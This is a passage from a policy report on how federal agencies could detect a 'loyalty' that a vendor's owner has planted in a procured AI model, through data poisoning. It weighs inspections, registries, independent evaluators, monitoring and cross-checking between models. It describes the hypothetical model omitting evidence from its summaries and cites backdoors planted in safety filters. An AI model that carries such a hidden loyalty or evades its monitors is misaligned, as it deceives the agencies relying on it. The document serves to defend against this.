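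They also estimate how much a very good data filter would help. Souly and colleagues' 250 planted documents contained about 287,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If a filter caught 99.9 percent of planted text, an attacker would need about 287 million tokens to get the same amount through, which is still only 0.00029 percent of the 100 trillion tokens that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model. The estimate assumes that such a model is as easy to corrupt as the small ones in the experiment, which nobody has shown. It also concerns an outsider trying to get past the filter, whereas Ostrand's owner can have the engineers turn it off for the chosen examples.

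These limits are a good reason not to treat a clean inspection as a guarantee, but inspection is still useful. To deceive an inspector, the owner would have to disguise the examples, alter the logs and keep the engineers' accounts consistent. Any of these steps could fail, and deception under the current rules requires none of them.

An inspection term should also cover records that a developer can realistically keep. A complete history would include the weights and data at every training step, which Banerjee and Aarne expect would take too much storage. A list of datasets, a log of changes to them and the names of the people who approved each change would be far smaller.

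### Trade secrets and security

Developers have security as well as commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters confidential, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can prepare harmful text that gets past it. If Ostrand had to send a full description of its training to every agency that bought a subscription, an intruder could steal it from many more places.

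This is a strong objection to wide disclosure but a weaker one to inspection, because a small cleared team could examine the records and weights on Ostrand's own computers and send agencies only its conclusions. The agencies would have to trust that team's judgment, but they would have better evidence than Ostrand's description of itself.

Keeping a product's existence secret is harder to defend. Hickok reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the advocacy group she works with, has asked OMB to require independent evaluation of vendors' claims and public registries of the AI systems that agencies buy. A registry would not reveal Ostrand's methods, but outside researchers would know which model to test and could ask it about the owner's companies without waiting for an agency to do so. Agencies would need exceptions for sensitive uses, since a list of intelligence tools could help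 an adversary.

### The cost of heavier terms

Contractors have already objected to GSA's much lighter terms. PSC asked the agency to phase the clause in and warned that it could disproportionately burden small businesses. GSA has to take such warnings seriously. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that its members alone account for a significant percentage of sales through GSA contracts.

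Low prices suggest that large developers badly want federal users. xAI agreed in September 2025 to provide Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI charged a dollar, as Hickok notes. They may accept some inconvenience to keep those users. But contracts at these prices bring in little revenue to pay for an inspection, so the government may have to cover the cost.

Weak security can also discourage purchases. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists the poisoning of models during training among the major risks from AI agents, and says many organizations delay or abandon agents because strong security standards are lacking. It quotes the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that security concerns at federal agencies "hinder adoption today". A credible standard could help honest vendors sell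 to cautious agencies. This is a better argument for a clear common standard than for 20 departments each writing their own inspection terms.

Banerjee and Aarne's proposed standards have three levels. The lowest is meant to protect against insiders and criminal groups with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million. The highest is meant to stop a state that can assign 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion to an attack. To help limit the cost, an agency could require the lowest level for an office assistant and a higher one for an intelligence tool. Their recommendations focus on developers of the most advanced models, so a small company that only resells Ostrand's product would not have to build such defenses itself.

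An agency might not need a new law to set such conditions. A 2026 executive order invites developers to let the government evaluate advanced models before release, but stresses that participation is voluntary. Tillipman's *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) argues that federal purchasing can make it mandatory anyway. Officials can therefore use purchasing terms to require inspections quickly, but they can just as quickly impose demands that Congress never considered.

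### The choice of evaluator

In the original case, federal agencies have good reason to look for the loyalty, since it serves a private owner against their interests. But if the owner were a close political ally of the president, officials might hesitate to investigate, or might not mind what they found.

The Foundation for American Innovation wants an evaluator outside the executive branch for this reason. *Conflict of Interest*, another version of its argument by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, suggests that the evaluator could be part of a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical questions. The evaluator would test commercial models as well as government versions, because congressional staff mostly use the same products as the public. The paper recommends that independent researchers start testing those products before Congress acts.

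Dillingham and colleagues expect some developers to welcome this. A company under pressure to plant a loyalty to an official in its model could reply that the evaluator would detect it. With current methods, the company could not back up that claim, at least for a narrow loyalty. They write that the technical tools for such evaluations already exist. But a tool that finds hidden behavior only some of the time cannot guarantee detection. The evaluator could still deter some misconduct, because an official or owner could not be sure of escaping detection.

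Even if the evaluator were independent of the president, the party that controls Congress could press it to investigate companies favored by the party's opponents and ignore those favored by its friends. Publishing the test methods after each round and applying the same tests to every major model would make such favoritism easier to see.

### Watching the model in use

Some proposals do not depend on proving that a model is clean. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the government treat models in sensitive settings somewhat like employees with security clearances. The government would test each model in realistic versions of its job, monitor it continuously, and withdraw its access if it behaved suspiciously. The paper is mainly about models that develop harmful goals without anyone planting them, but a monitor can flag a suspicious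 action whatever its cause.

Monitoring works best against visible acts, such as sending a file to an outsider. Ostrand's model mostly does harm by leaving things out, so a monitor would need to know what a complete summary should contain. The agency could get a rough idea by giving the same documents to a second company's model. If the second model's summaries repeatedly included evidence that Ostrand's left out, and it usually concerned the same owner's businesses, an analyst would have good reason to investigate. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from several developers so that employees can use one model to check another's work.

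This would roughly double the number of model requests, and the two models' outputs would often differ for harmless reasons. The agency could limit the extra work by checking a random sample of routine summaries and every summary that supports an important decision. Unlike an inspection, this check does not need Ostrand's cooperation or any information about its training.

The agency also has to keep the records. Forethought proposes that Congress require comprehensive logs of government AI use and classify them as federal records. It also proposes giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security work. It acknowledges that such rules may slow adoption and prefers safeguards that do not significantly weaken what the government can do with AI. Logs would let an investigator reconstruct what Ostrand's model had omitted over several years, even if the first warning came from a whistleblower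 long after the purchase.

The agency should not buy the monitor from Ostrand. If Ostrand supplied both the assistant and the monitor that checks it, the company's owner could have the engineers train both to ignore the same evidence. Forethought cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 planted training examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter for AI models, without weakening the filter enough to show up in ordinary testing.
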